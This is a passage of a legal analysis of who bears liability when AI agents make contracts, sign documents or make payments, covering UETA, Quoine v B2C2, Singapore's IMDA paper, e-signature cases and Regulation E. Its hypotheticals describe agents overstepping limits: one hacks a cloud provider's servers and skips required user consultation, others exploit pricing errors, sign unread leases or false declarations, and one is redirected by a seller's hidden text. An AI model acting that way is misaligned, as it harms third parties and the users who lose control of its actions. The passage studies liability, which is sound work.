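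But the rule covers only an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. The drafters confirmed that it does not cover errors by the electronic agent, which they called system errors. If the owner's AI agent placed the order, no individual made a mistake in dealing with the site, so the owner cannot use the rule to undo the purchase. If the site had no confirmation screen, he could therefore be entitled to undo a mistaken $20,000 purchase he made himself, but could have to pay for the same purchase if his agent made it.

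He might argue that he did make an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, because the developer runs the AI agent on its own servers. But the drafters describe an electronic agent as the tool of whoever employs it, which suggests that the agent is his. Even if his argument succeeded, the rule is designed to cancel a record that the other person received. Here that person would be the developer, who is not the one asking for $20,000.

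Section 10 was supposed to encourage sellers to build confirmation screens, which help a human who meant to type 100 but typed 1,000 catch the mistake. But an AI agent that has misread its instructions may confirm an order for 1,000 units because that is the number it was trying to buy.

In all these variations, UETA divides the loss only between buyer and seller. If the owner has to pay, he may have a claim against the developer under their contract or product liability law. His bank or card issuer may also owe him a refund under separate payment rules.

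### Rules in other countries

UETA's drafters took part of section 14 from a model law on electronic commerce by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Its attribution rule is more direct than UETA's and avoids the circular wording of section 9. Between the parties, an automated system's action is attributed by the procedure they agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. Lawyers could still argue about who "uses" an agent that a platform runs for a customer.

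Under the model law, the other party also may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The order for 1,000 units would therefore be treated as the owner's at first, and he would then try to show that the wholesaler should have noticed it was unintended. In practice this resembles the American law of mistake, but a court could apply a rule written for software instead of adapting one written for people.

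Australia's provision is narrower. Under section 15C of the Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made through automated message systems is not invalid solely because no human being reviewed each step or the resulting contract. Like E-SIGN's clause, it does not establish whose contract it is. Another provision of the Act binds a person to an electronic communication only if that person sent or authorised it, though the ordinary rules on apparent authority still apply. An owner whose agent was told to buy 100 but ordered more could at least argue that he never authorised the larger order. That argument would be weaker under the drafters' comments on UETA's section 9.

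The European Union has approached the subject through consumer protection. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation on unfair commercial practices that the European Parliament and the Council must still agree to. It covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not help a shop owner buying stock. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš's report for the Czech trade site CIOtrends, describes the proposal's rules on software that makes contracts for consumers.

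The proposal covers any software that can make decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention. Its definition is separate from the one in the EU's AI Act, and the law firm Bristows, which Dolejš cites, thinks it may include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. One likely case is a printer that reorders its own ink, an example from Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6 Automated Contracting*.

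A business offering such software would have to make each consumer choose, at first use, how much control to keep over its purchases. The consumer could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet chosen criteria such as a maximum price, or let the software buy without confirmation, and could change the setting at any time. Before the consumer confirms a contract, the software would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

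The proposal also addresses divided loyalty, which UETA's comments on electronic agents do not discuss. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission used, says the duty to inform is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Chargeflow, a company that handles disputed card payments, reports in its guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that a provider that earns money for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, would have to disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation. This would apply even if the consumer had chosen full autonomy.

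Suppose a consumer tells software to order 100 bottles of wine for a wedding and to ask for confirmation of anything above €2,500, but receives 1,000 bottles at €20 each without being asked. The provider would have broken the proposed regulation, which would apply to it directly, and in large cross-border cases the Commission could fine a business up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The fine would not cancel the order. According to Chargeflow, the proposal leaves the validity of the contract to national law. Using an AI agent would not waive consumer rights, so the consumer's better protection may be the existing right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

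Manipulated pages also raise a problem of definition. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour. A seller whose hidden text redirected an AI agent might argue that it had manipulated a program, not a consumer. The broader wording about economic behaviour would probably defeat that defence, since the consumer pays for something he did not want, but Article 10 would be safer if it mentioned the consumer's software.

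Before the EU's Digital Fairness Act was proposed, the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from the European consumer organisation BEUC called for clearer rules on AI contracting, citing the unexpected actions of AI systems. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), published the same day as the proposal, left open whether the Act would protect consumers well enough when they use AI agents. The proposal's settings would let consumers limit what an agent may buy, but a seller who had in good faith shipped an agent's order of 1,000 bottles could still demand payment, and whether the consumer owed it could differ among the 27 member states.

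## Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade: Quoine v B2C2

UETA leaves most mistaken orders to the general law of mistake, which often depends on what the other side knew. When both sides use software, a contract may exist before any human knows about it. Singapore's courts faced this problem in a cryptocurrency dispute, first in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019) and then in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

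### Trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. By its own estimate, it also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers that let customers buy or sell at any time. A program generated these orders from prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody at Quoine noticed, because the program's error notifications were off.

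Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining orders. Late on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, no longer had enough collateral for the ether they had borrowed from Quoine. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price to repay the loans. The first purchases for Pulsar cost the normal rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. As the cheaper offers ran out, the price rose to 1 bitcoin and then to 10.

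The offers at about 10 bitcoin came from B2C2, an English trading company. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software, which normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. He had added a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would keep running if there were too few orders.

B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin, at either 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether. At the rates B2C2's software used for internal checks, the bitcoin was worth about $3.7 million and the ether about $15,000. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, counted seven trades and the majority on appeal counted 13, but their totals were the same. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 because Quoine had not programmed it to check the balance.

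At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's conditions that made a filled order "irreversible". A few weeks earlier, Quoine had posted a web page warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the page was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not given customers proper notice of a new term. Quoine's main remaining defence was mistake.

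### What the other side must know

Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a court may refuse to enforce a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. Singapore has two versions of the doctrine. At common law, the contract is void if the mistake concerns a term of the contract, such as the price, and the other side actually knew about it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as actual knowledge. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, the court can set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

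The leading Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), shows how this works between people. An employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a $3,854 laser printer to $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers before anyone corrected it. Some of the buyers, who had ordered hundreds of printers between them, sued to enforce the sales. They lost because the court found they had known the price was a mistake.

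In *Quoine*, no human on either side knew of the trades as they happened. Quoine asked the judges to consider what the parties would have known and agreed if they had met on the floor of an exchange that night. Thorley refused because the parties had chosen to trade without human involvement, and the majority on appeal agreed with him.

### The majority looks to the programmer

Four of the five appeal judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They accepted, as American legislatures do in UETA, that programs can form a contract whose terms no human has seen. They held that nobody had been mistaken about a term. Both programs had worked as designed, and Pulsar and Tomita had merely assumed that the exchange would not fail. This defeated the common-law defence. But the judges left open whether someone mistaken about the circumstances of a contract can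 get relief in equity, so they also considered what B2C2 knew.

To assess knowledge, the majority looked to the programmer. Thorley had considered Boonen's state of mind when Boonen wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority extended the period up to the moment of contract, as the law firm WongPartnership points out in *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. The longer period covers someone who learns of a mistake while the program is running and lets it keep running in order to profit. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that the offer would "only ever" attract someone who was mistaken, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

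Some of the evidence counted against Boonen. In 2016 he had cut the deep price from about 50 bitcoin to 10, partly so that the exchange would not reject the orders, and Quoine's expert took this as a sign that he wanted the orders to be filled. Boonen said he had wanted prices that B2C2 "would not regret". But Thorley accepted that Boonen's main aims were to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He found that Boonen had thought a trade at the deep price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. He called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority added that a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake would hardly have sent that email.

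The words "only ever" make the test very hard to meet. Read literally, they would protect a programmer who expected nine out of ten trades at some price to be mistakes, because the tenth might be genuine. Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had already criticised the trial judgment for expecting a programmer to know about a future mistake, "a la Nostradamus". The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. This is a good answer when someone wrote the program as a trap, but it does not help the mistaken party when the programmer never thought about such mistakes.

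The majority limited their rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. They added that B2C2's software could do only what its programmer had told it to. This second property matters more for finding a state of mind. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so the court could trace the trades to his choice and ask him why he had made it. An engineer could set up a large language model to give the same answer every time, but no one would have chosen that answer as Boonen chose the price. Thorley had recognised that the law might need to develop for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

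### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that there was no mistake about a term but would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He thought any reasonable trader who learned of the trades and the state of the market could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 had reached that conclusion itself, in an email that Thorley did not mention in his judgment. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Lord Mance wrote, and people who use them should not have to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

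The majority thought this test artificial because the parties could have bargained for a right to review their trades but had not. Lord Mance thought it more artificial to judge a trade by what a programmer had believed months earlier and ignore the market conditions that a court would normally examine first.

Lord Mance's approach would make automated trades less certain. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. He replied that a court could refuse to undo a trade if this would harm an innocent third party, and that nobody had raised this objection. He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness because the same failure could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had chewed through a cable.

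The majority held Quoine liable to B2C2 for breach of contract, with damages still to be assessed. That left the loss, at least initially, with the company whose oversight had caused the problem. The result would be harder to defend if the party that gained from a mistake had used software that could detect it.

### An AI agent that buys at a mistaken price

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives to study such cases. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) called it an open question whether the *Quoine* analysis applies to AI agents. An agent may make choices that neither its programmer nor its user contemplated. IMDA also warned that whoever controls the agent might then deny liability by arguing that it had behaved unexpectedly.

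Suppose a wholesaler's employee mistypes the price of a $3,854 printer as $66. Overnight, a shop owner's AI agent buys 400 of them. One company developed the agent, and a separate purchasing service deploys it for shops. The agent's log contains the line "price is probably an error, order before it is corrected". The wholesaler discovers the mistake in the morning and refuses to deliver.

The developer is the closest equivalent to Boonen, but it built a general-purpose agent and wrote no rule about printers. It presumably knew that some online prices are wrong. It did not know that sellers would accept the agent's orders only by mistake, because most of the agent's purchases are ordinary. Boonen was also a director of B2C2, so it was natural for the Singapore judges to treat his knowledge as the company's. The developer is not a party to the sale, and a court would need some further reason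 to treat its knowledge as the shop owner's.

The purchasing service would be a better candidate if it had told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy before sellers could correct them. That instruction would resemble the trap Quoine accused Boonen of setting. The longer period the majority adopted would also help the wholesaler if an employee of the service saw an alert about the order and let it proceed. But the wholesaler would still have to connect the service's knowledge to the shop owner, perhaps by showing that the service was buying on his behalf.

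The shop owner was asleep. If he read the log only the next morning, he learned of the mistake too late for his knowledge to count under the majority's rule, just as Boonen did. But IMDA's working group thought that the law could "look through" the agent to him if he had told it to exploit pricing errors. A general instruction to find cheap printers would probably not be enough.

The only remaining evidence is the log itself. A human buyer who wrote the same line in an email would probably lose, as the buyers in the 2005 case did. For the wholesaler to win on this evidence, the court would have to hold that a business knows whatever its software records. *Bockhorst*, the American insurance case, does not establish that rule, because the knowledge there belonged to human employees. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, so the ordinary rule that imputes an agent's knowledge to the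 principal does not clearly apply.

The log may also be unreliable. IMDA noted that a model's written reasoning is statistical output, not a direct record of how it reached a decision, and may leave out steps. If logs counted as knowledge, businesses would have a reason to keep fewer of them. The record-keeping requirements suggested by the working group would reduce that incentive.

Under the majority's rule, the shop owner could well keep the printers because no human knew of the mistake in time. Lord Mance's test gives the better result here. Any reasonable buyer would recognise a 98% discount as a probable mistake, so the court could set the sale aside without deciding who knew what. His test would be harder to apply to a 60% discount, which might be a clearance sale. IMDA similarly objected that commercial certainty would suffer if contracts depended on what a court later thought commercially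 reasonable.

### When the agent harms a stranger

The parties to a sale can avoid some of these problems by agreement. IMDA gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases weekly and negotiates a right to reverse them within a week. Such a term does not help people who have no contract with the user or the companies behind the agent.

The working group tested this with an invented case. Alice tells a personal assistant agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. She has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud company, whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the company's servers to get them. This prolongs the outage and exposes the documents of other people, some of whom suffer identity theft. The agent records in its reasoning that it should have consulted Alice, but that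 she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

A negligence claim would require a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care and a reasonably foreseeable type of harm, but not proof that Alice or the companies behind the agent knew about the hack. Some members thought existing law was adequate, because the exact way the harm occurs need not be foreseeable. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial loss even if it never imagines that the agent will steal from other users' accounts. Others argued that everyone now knows that agents behave unpredictably and accepts that risk by using them. But hacking is very different from booking a class, and the group accepted that the harm might occur even if everyone had taken reasonable care. There might then be a responsibility gap, with nobody liable for an act that a human assistant would be liable for.

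The group disagreed about whether strict liability, which does not depend on fault, should close the gap. One option would require a single company to compensate victims first, then let it recover the money from others who had contributed to the harm. Opponents worried about open-ended liability and about treating careful companies the same as careless ones. Supporters replied that even careful companies had released agents they knew to be unpredictable. Compromises included capping damages or limiting the rule to high-risk uses, but IMDA did not recommend any of them. Strict liability could compensate the people whose documents Alice's agent exposed without anyone having to find a human who knew about the hack. It would not settle the dispute over the printers, because a court would still have to decide whether the sale was binding.

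## Electronic signatures when no person signs

Two programs can make a valid contract that a court will refuse to enforce because nobody signed it. Most contracts need no signature, but most American states have a version of the Statute of Frauds, an English act of 1677 that made certain promises unenforceable without a signed record. According to MSN Law Office, an American law firm, these state laws cover personal guarantees, leases and other agreements about land, services that nobody can complete within a year, and sales of goods for $500 or more. The shop owner's mistaken order for $20,000 of stock would therefore usually need a signature.

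Proving that a record is attributable to a person does not prove that the person signed it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafted UETA, gave the example of a contract that requires one side to give notice. A notice attributable to that side can be effective without a signature. Section 9 may likewise attribute an AI agent's email to the agent's user, but a court may still have to decide whether the user signed it.

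### What the definition requires

E-SIGN (OpenJurist, *15 U.S.C. § 7006*, 2000) and UETA define an electronic signature in almost the same words, as an electronic sound, symbol or process that is attached to a record or logically connected with it, and that a person has "executed or adopted" with "the intent to sign the record". An AI agent easily satisfies the first part of this definition, since a name typed in the box at the end of a lease is a symbol attached to the lease. The second part is harder to satisfy because it requires a person and an intent, and neither statute counts software as a person.

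UETA's drafters called intention the "critical element" of a signature and gave little weight to the technology used. A voice on an answering machine can be a signature if the speaker intends it as one, but a cryptographic key used only to get into a system is not a signature. A shopper who clicks "I agree" signs by adopting the website's process, because the circumstances show that he intends to buy the goods.

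A person executes a mark by making it, and adopts a mark by accepting as their own one that someone or something else made. When software types a person's name, the other side will therefore usually argue that the person adopted it. Neither statute specifies when the person must do so. But the person must intend to sign "the record", and it is hard to intend to sign a document you do not know exists.

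The drafters' example of the reordering computer supports the opposing view, because they attributed both the order and the signature to the owner. But they also noted that courts had disagreed about whether a printed letterhead on a fax was a signature, depending on whether they found an intention to sign. The example therefore seems to assume that the owner, when he set up the computer, intended its orders to be sent under his name. That assumption is fair for a machine that issues one kind of document, but much less safe for an AI agent that might sign anything from a parking permit to a mortgage.

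### Three automatic marks

Judges first faced this problem with ordinary office equipment. In *Parma Tile Mosaic & Marble Co. v. Short*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1996, a subcontractor wanted to buy ceramic tile from Parma Tile, which was reluctant to sell without a guarantee. The general contractor, MRLS Construction, then faxed Parma a document. Parma said it was a guarantee, and MRLS said it was only an unsigned proposal. Nobody had written a name at the bottom, but MRLS had programmed its fax machine to print "MRLS Construction" at the top of every page it sent.

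Parma supplied the tile. Sime's principal, Fred Short, died in April 1990 with invoices unpaid, and Parma asked MRLS for the money. Two lower courts thought the fax header was enough to count as a signature, but the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, unanimously disagreed. The machine printed the name regardless of the page's content, and Judge Smith held that programming it to do so did not show an intention to authenticate every later fax. Parma failed to prove the required intent to authenticate "the particular writing at issue".

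The English case of *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006) also involved a guarantee. Nilesh Mehta was a director of a company that owed money to a Portuguese bedmaker. According to the law firm CMS, he asked a member of his staff to email the bedmaker's solicitors and offer his personal guarantee for £25,000 if they adjourned a hearing about winding up his company. His name appeared nowhere in the text, but the email system had automatically put his address at the top.

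According to legalguide.ie's *Written Proof*, Judge Pelling accepted that the email was otherwise an adequate written record of the guarantee, but compared the address to the number a fax machine prints on a page. Because the address was "incidental" and there was no evidence that somebody had meant it as a signature, the guarantee was unenforceable. If Mehta or his employee had typed Mehta's name in the body of the email, that would have been enough.

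In *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), the County Court at Manchester held that an automatic email footer did count as a signature. Neighbours beside Lake Windermere were disputing a right of way to a jetty. Shortly before the tribunal hearing, their solicitors agreed that Mr and Mrs Neocleous would buy the jetty plot for £175,000. Ms Rees's solicitor, David Tear, set out the terms in an email and typed "Many thanks". Microsoft Outlook added his name, job title and contact details underneath, as it did to most of his emails. The tribunal cancelled the hearing. English law requires a signature for a sale of land, and when Rees later wanted the hearing reinstated, she argued that the footer was not one.

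Judge Pearce ordered the sale to go ahead. He reasoned that somebody had once chosen to set up the footer, that Tear knew it would appear, and that "Many thanks" suggested Tear was relying on it to sign off. He also noted that the recipient could not tell whether Tear had typed his name or Outlook had added it, and that either way the name appeared where people normally sign.

Software placed the mark in all three cases, so automation cannot explain the different results. Tear's mark, unlike those of MRLS and Mehta, looked like a signature under words he had written himself. The New York and Manchester judges still disagreed about how much a general setting can prove. Judge Smith gave almost no weight to the programming of the fax machine, while Judge Pearce found it difficult to distinguish such a setting from typing the name each time.

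New York courts later became somewhat more willing to accept email signatures. Law360 describes *Page v. Muze*, in which an appeal court held that an email signature block was not enough by itself, and dates the change to 2004. In *Rosenfeld v Zerneck* (2004), a trial court in Brooklyn accepted a name the sender had typed at the end of an email, but the buyers still lost because the email left out essential terms of the sale.

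In one way, an AI agent's mark is more like a signature than a fax header is. The agent finds the signature line and types the name there because the document calls for a signature. But humans are less involved than in any of these cases. MRLS had decided to send the fax, Mehta had told his employee to make the offer, and Tear had written every term. None of the judges had to consider a document that no human on the signing side had seen.

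### Rules that require a human signer

A company can sign under UETA and E-SIGN because both count it as a person. Some other rules accept only human beings as signers, which makes it harder to treat an AI agent's mark as a signature.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties electronic signatures to individuals in its rules for the electronic records that drug makers and other regulated companies must keep. Part 11 of its regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), defines an electronic signature as symbols "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" to be the binding equivalent of that individual's handwritten signature. Under eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements*, each signature must be unique to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it. The signed record must also show what the signature means, such as approval, responsibility or authorship.

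Suppose an AI agent uses a chemist's password to approve a laboratory result that she has not seen. She might argue that she "authorized" the signature in advance, a word that appears in the FDA's definition of an electronic signature but not in E-SIGN's. But the FDA's definition refers to authorizing symbols to stand for her handwritten signature, and a handwritten approval of a result she never saw would also be misleading. The ban on reassigning a signature to "anyone else" may not apply, because software is arguably not "anyone". If the signature is invalid, the FDA can still hold the company responsible, because the company has probably failed to keep a proper record.

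Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), a signatory is a natural person, meaning a human being, and an organisation uses an electronic seal instead. Namirial, a company that sells signing services, explains that a signature mainly expresses consent, while a seal protects a document's integrity and shows where it came from. Organisations could sign under the earlier EU directive until July 2016.

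A seal suits some of the work that businesses give to AI agents, such as issuing invoices, because a company could let its agent seal them without pretending that a human had approved each one. A seal is little use where the other side needs consent, which an AI agent cannot give because it is not a natural person. The Regulation's "advanced" signature, a more secure type, must also use signing data that the signatory can keep "under his sole control". A user who hands her signing key to an agent on a developer's servers may struggle to meet that condition. However, the Regulation does not change national rules about the form of contracts, so a sale that needs no signature under those rules can be valid without one.

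Declarations under penalty of perjury raise the hardest problem for accountability. Federal law often allows a signed declaration to replace a sworn affidavit, and it is a crime to wilfully sign one as true without believing it. If an AI agent writes a false declaration and signs it with the name of a user who never reads it, a court could hold that nobody signed it and ignore the document. If the court instead held that the user had adopted the signature in advance, the filing could be valid, but a prosecutor would still have to prove perjury by showing that she disbelieved a statement she had never seen.

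A human assistant who knowingly did the same thing could face prosecution. When an agent does it, there may be a responsibility gap unless the user knew that the agent was likely to write something false. Rejecting the declaration limits the harm only if the court discovers in time how the agent made it.

### A two-year lease the tenant never read

Suppose a woman moving to a new city tells her AI agent to find an apartment for under $2,000 a month and "deal with the paperwork". The agent chooses one at $1,900. It types her name in the signature box of a two-year lease, which commits her to $45,600 in rent, and emails it to the landlord. He signs it too and turns other applicants away. A week later she learns about the lease, which she has not read. She had assumed she would rent for a year, and she refuses to move in.

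E-SIGN expressly covers leases of real property, and UETA's drafters found no good reason to exclude them, so a lease can be signed electronically. In New York, a lease for more than a year needs the signature of the party it is being enforced against, or of that party's lawful agent with written authority. The tenant's typed instruction might be written authority, but her software is not a lawful agent because it is not a person. The landlord must therefore show that she signed the lease herself.

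No ruling has surfaced so far on whether a name typed by an AI agent is its user's signature. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reported in June that few American laws or judicial decisions explicitly mention AI agents. A court could interpret the tenant's conduct in at least three ways.

A court could hold that the tenant adopted the mark in advance when she told the agent to deal with the paperwork. UETA's example of the reordering computer supports this, and so does Judge Pearce's view of the email footer. The landlord could then enforce the full two years, though in many states he would have to try to find another tenant. The tenant would be like anyone who signs without reading, and courts usually hold such people to what they signed. She might try to recover the money from the developer, but Proskauer found that the terms of early AI agent devices generally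 disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover certain claims.

*Parma Tile* is the main obstacle to this reading, since the tenant had no particular lease in mind. Much depends on her instruction. She would have intended to sign a document very like this one if she had told the agent to sign a two-year lease on any apartment under $2,000, but not if she had asked it only to search. Her instruction to "deal with the paperwork" falls between the two, and she had set a maximum rent but no lease length.

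Assent is also harder to locate when it is spread across settings and permissions, as Patel points out in *Contracting by Agent*. Months before she thought of moving, the tenant may have ticked a box that let the agent act without asking. Under UETA's comment, intention comes from the "programming and use" of a machine, but Proskauer notes that the developer who programs it and the person who uses it may want different things. If the developer had built the agent to prefer landlords who pay a commission, the choice of a long lease might reflect the developer's intention more than the tenant's.

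A court could instead treat the agent as the tenant's pen, which would make the signature hers. This is the best result for the landlord and the worst for the tenant, who could not rely on the limits of her instruction. The reading makes sense if she looks at the lease and tells the agent to sign it, but it makes little sense here, where the agent chose the apartment and the length of the lease. UETA's drafters called an electronic agent a tool, but a person can be responsible for what a tool does without intending to sign a document, and the definition of an electronic signature requires that intent.

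The court could also hold that no one signed, because the tenant did not intend to sign this lease and the software's intention, if it has one, does not count. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the D.C. Circuit similarly reasoned that machines lack the legal capacity to sign a transfer of copyright. If no one signed, the tenant owes nothing under the lease and the landlord loses the rent he would have earned from another applicant.

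If a human assistant had signed without authority, the landlord could usually have recovered that loss from the assistant. American agency law generally treats someone who makes a contract for another person as promising that he has authority to do so. Software cannot make that promise or pay damages for breaking it. Unless the tenant or the developer was careless in a way the law recognises, the landlord has no one to recover the loss from, which is a responsibility gap.

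The tenant might even benefit from this. Because the landlord signed the lease, she could hold him to it if rents rose and deny her own signature if they fell. She would lose this choice once she adopted the mark, which she would probably do by reading the lease and moving in. Neither statute requires her to adopt the mark before the agent types it.

Because the tenant's instruction was so vague, a court would probably ask how the signature looked to the landlord. *Parma Tile* quotes an older New York decision under which the intent to authenticate may be "actual or apparent", and a name in a signature box looks much more deliberate than a fax header. Appearance alone cannot be enough, because a forged signature can look real but does not bind the person it names. The landlord would also need to point to something the tenant did. She gave the agent her name, access to her email and responsibility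 for the paperwork, which may well be enough. Her best reply is that a limit on the monthly rent does not show she was willing to pay it for two years.

### What signing services allow

Companies that run signing services can avoid some of these disputes by requiring a human signer. Docusign's general terms (2025) define an authorised user as "an individual natural person" and make the customer responsible for all use of its account. Docusign's *Web Plan Service Schedules* define a signer as a person chosen by an authorised user to act on a document, and then call that person "such individual". Adobe's terms for partner companies are wider, since the end user who signs may be "any individual or company". Neither company's definition mentions software.

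Docusign has nevertheless opened its service to AI agents. In June 2026 one of its product managers, posting as Brendyn.Alexander (2026), wrote in *Questions about installing and using Docusign MCP Server connectors* that agents such as Claude and ChatGPT could create agreements, send them for signature, automate the steps around them and analyse completed ones. The company's chief product officer, Sheldon, announced general availability for 30 September in *The Agreement Layer for the Modern Agentic Enterprise* and described analysis, sending and tracking. Neither lists signing as something an agent can do.

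This arrangement does not stop the tenant's agent from signing. If it can read her email, it may be able to open the landlord's signing link and click the button. The landlord would then have a record of her email address and the time of the click, which shows that someone or something with access to her inbox clicked. Docusign's terms would not settle whether she had signed, because her obligations to Docusign as a customer or user are separate from the lease. UETA's drafters mentioned a simpler check, a telephone call to confirm who sent a document. If the landlord had called the tenant before turning away the other applicants, she could have told him that she wanted only a year.

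## Mistaken payments by AI agents: Regulation E

An AI agent can pay for a mistaken order within seconds of placing it, so its user often has to recover money that has already been paid. If the money came from an American consumer's bank account, she can first ask the bank to refund it. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, banks bear most of the loss when somebody takes money from such an account electronically without authority. According to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, this protection gave people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to debit cards. The association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the protection may not apply to payments by AI agents.

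Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not protect the shop owner who received ten times too much stock. State law governs business payments. As the law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorized it.

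### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, defines an unauthorized transfer in *§ 1005.2 Definitions* as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. "Person" means "a natural person or an organization", including corporations, trusts and government agencies. This definition is harder to apply to software than the Dictionary Act's open-ended list, because a program would have to be a human being or an organization to qualify.

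Of the definition's three exclusions, the most important for AI agents covers transfers by anyone to whom the consumer furnished an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that she no longer authorizes that person's transfers. Under the official comment, it also covers a family member or co-worker who "exceeds the authority given", so the consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers.

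If a transfer is unauthorized, the consumer's share of the loss depends mainly on how quickly she reports it. Kenneth Benton of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia sets out the limits in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025):

- She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or code was lost or stolen.
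- She owes at most $500 if she takes longer but reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorized transfer.
- After those 60 days, she has no limit on her liability for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

If nobody lost or stole a card or code, she owes nothing as long as she reports the transfer within the 60 days.

### A $40 errand that costs $4,000

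Suppose a woman enters her debit card number in an AI agent's app and tells the agent to buy a $40 toaster. The agent orders 100 toasters, and $4,000 leaves her checking account. Regulation E determines only whether her bank must put the money back. Contract law determines whether she owes the seller, and UETA's right to cancel an individual's mistaken order does not extend to an agent's error.

If a court treats the agent as the woman's tool, as UETA's drafters did, no other person initiated the transfer. The transfer therefore falls outside the definition, and she bears the full $4,000, as she would if she had typed 100 by mistake.

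Her case is stronger if the court looks to the provider, the company that runs the agent for her. The provider is a corporation and therefore a person, and its servers sent her card number to the seller, so a court could find that it initiated the transfer. She had authorized $40, and because only actual authority matters under Regulation E, the bank cannot rely on the payment having looked genuine.

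She would still have to show that she received no benefit. Lande (2026) identifies this requirement as a problem for consumers who dispute an agent's purchases in *New Reg E Liability*, a post written for banks. If the toasters arrive, she has the one she wanted, and the definition has no rule for a purchase that is only partly useful. Her case is stronger if the seller never delivers or if she sends everything back. If she shows that she received no benefit and reports the transfer in time, she owes nothing, because her card was not lost or stolen.

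But the exclusion for furnished access devices probably defeats this claim. She gave the provider her card number, and the provider exceeded her instructions, so under the official comment she is liable for the full $4,000. Goodwin regards this as largely settled, whether the third party is human or AI. The Consumer Bankers Association says only that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

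She can end this liability by telling the bank that she no longer authorizes the provider's transfers, but that protects her only from later ones. The rule works reasonably well when a co-worker has borrowed a card, but it is much less useful against software that can spend the money before she notices.

Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* describes uncertainty over whether an AI agent is a "person" under this exclusion, but the woman loses either way. If the agent is a person, the exclusion applies because she furnished it with an access device. If it is not, the exclusion does not cover it, but the transfer is unauthorized only if some other person initiated it.

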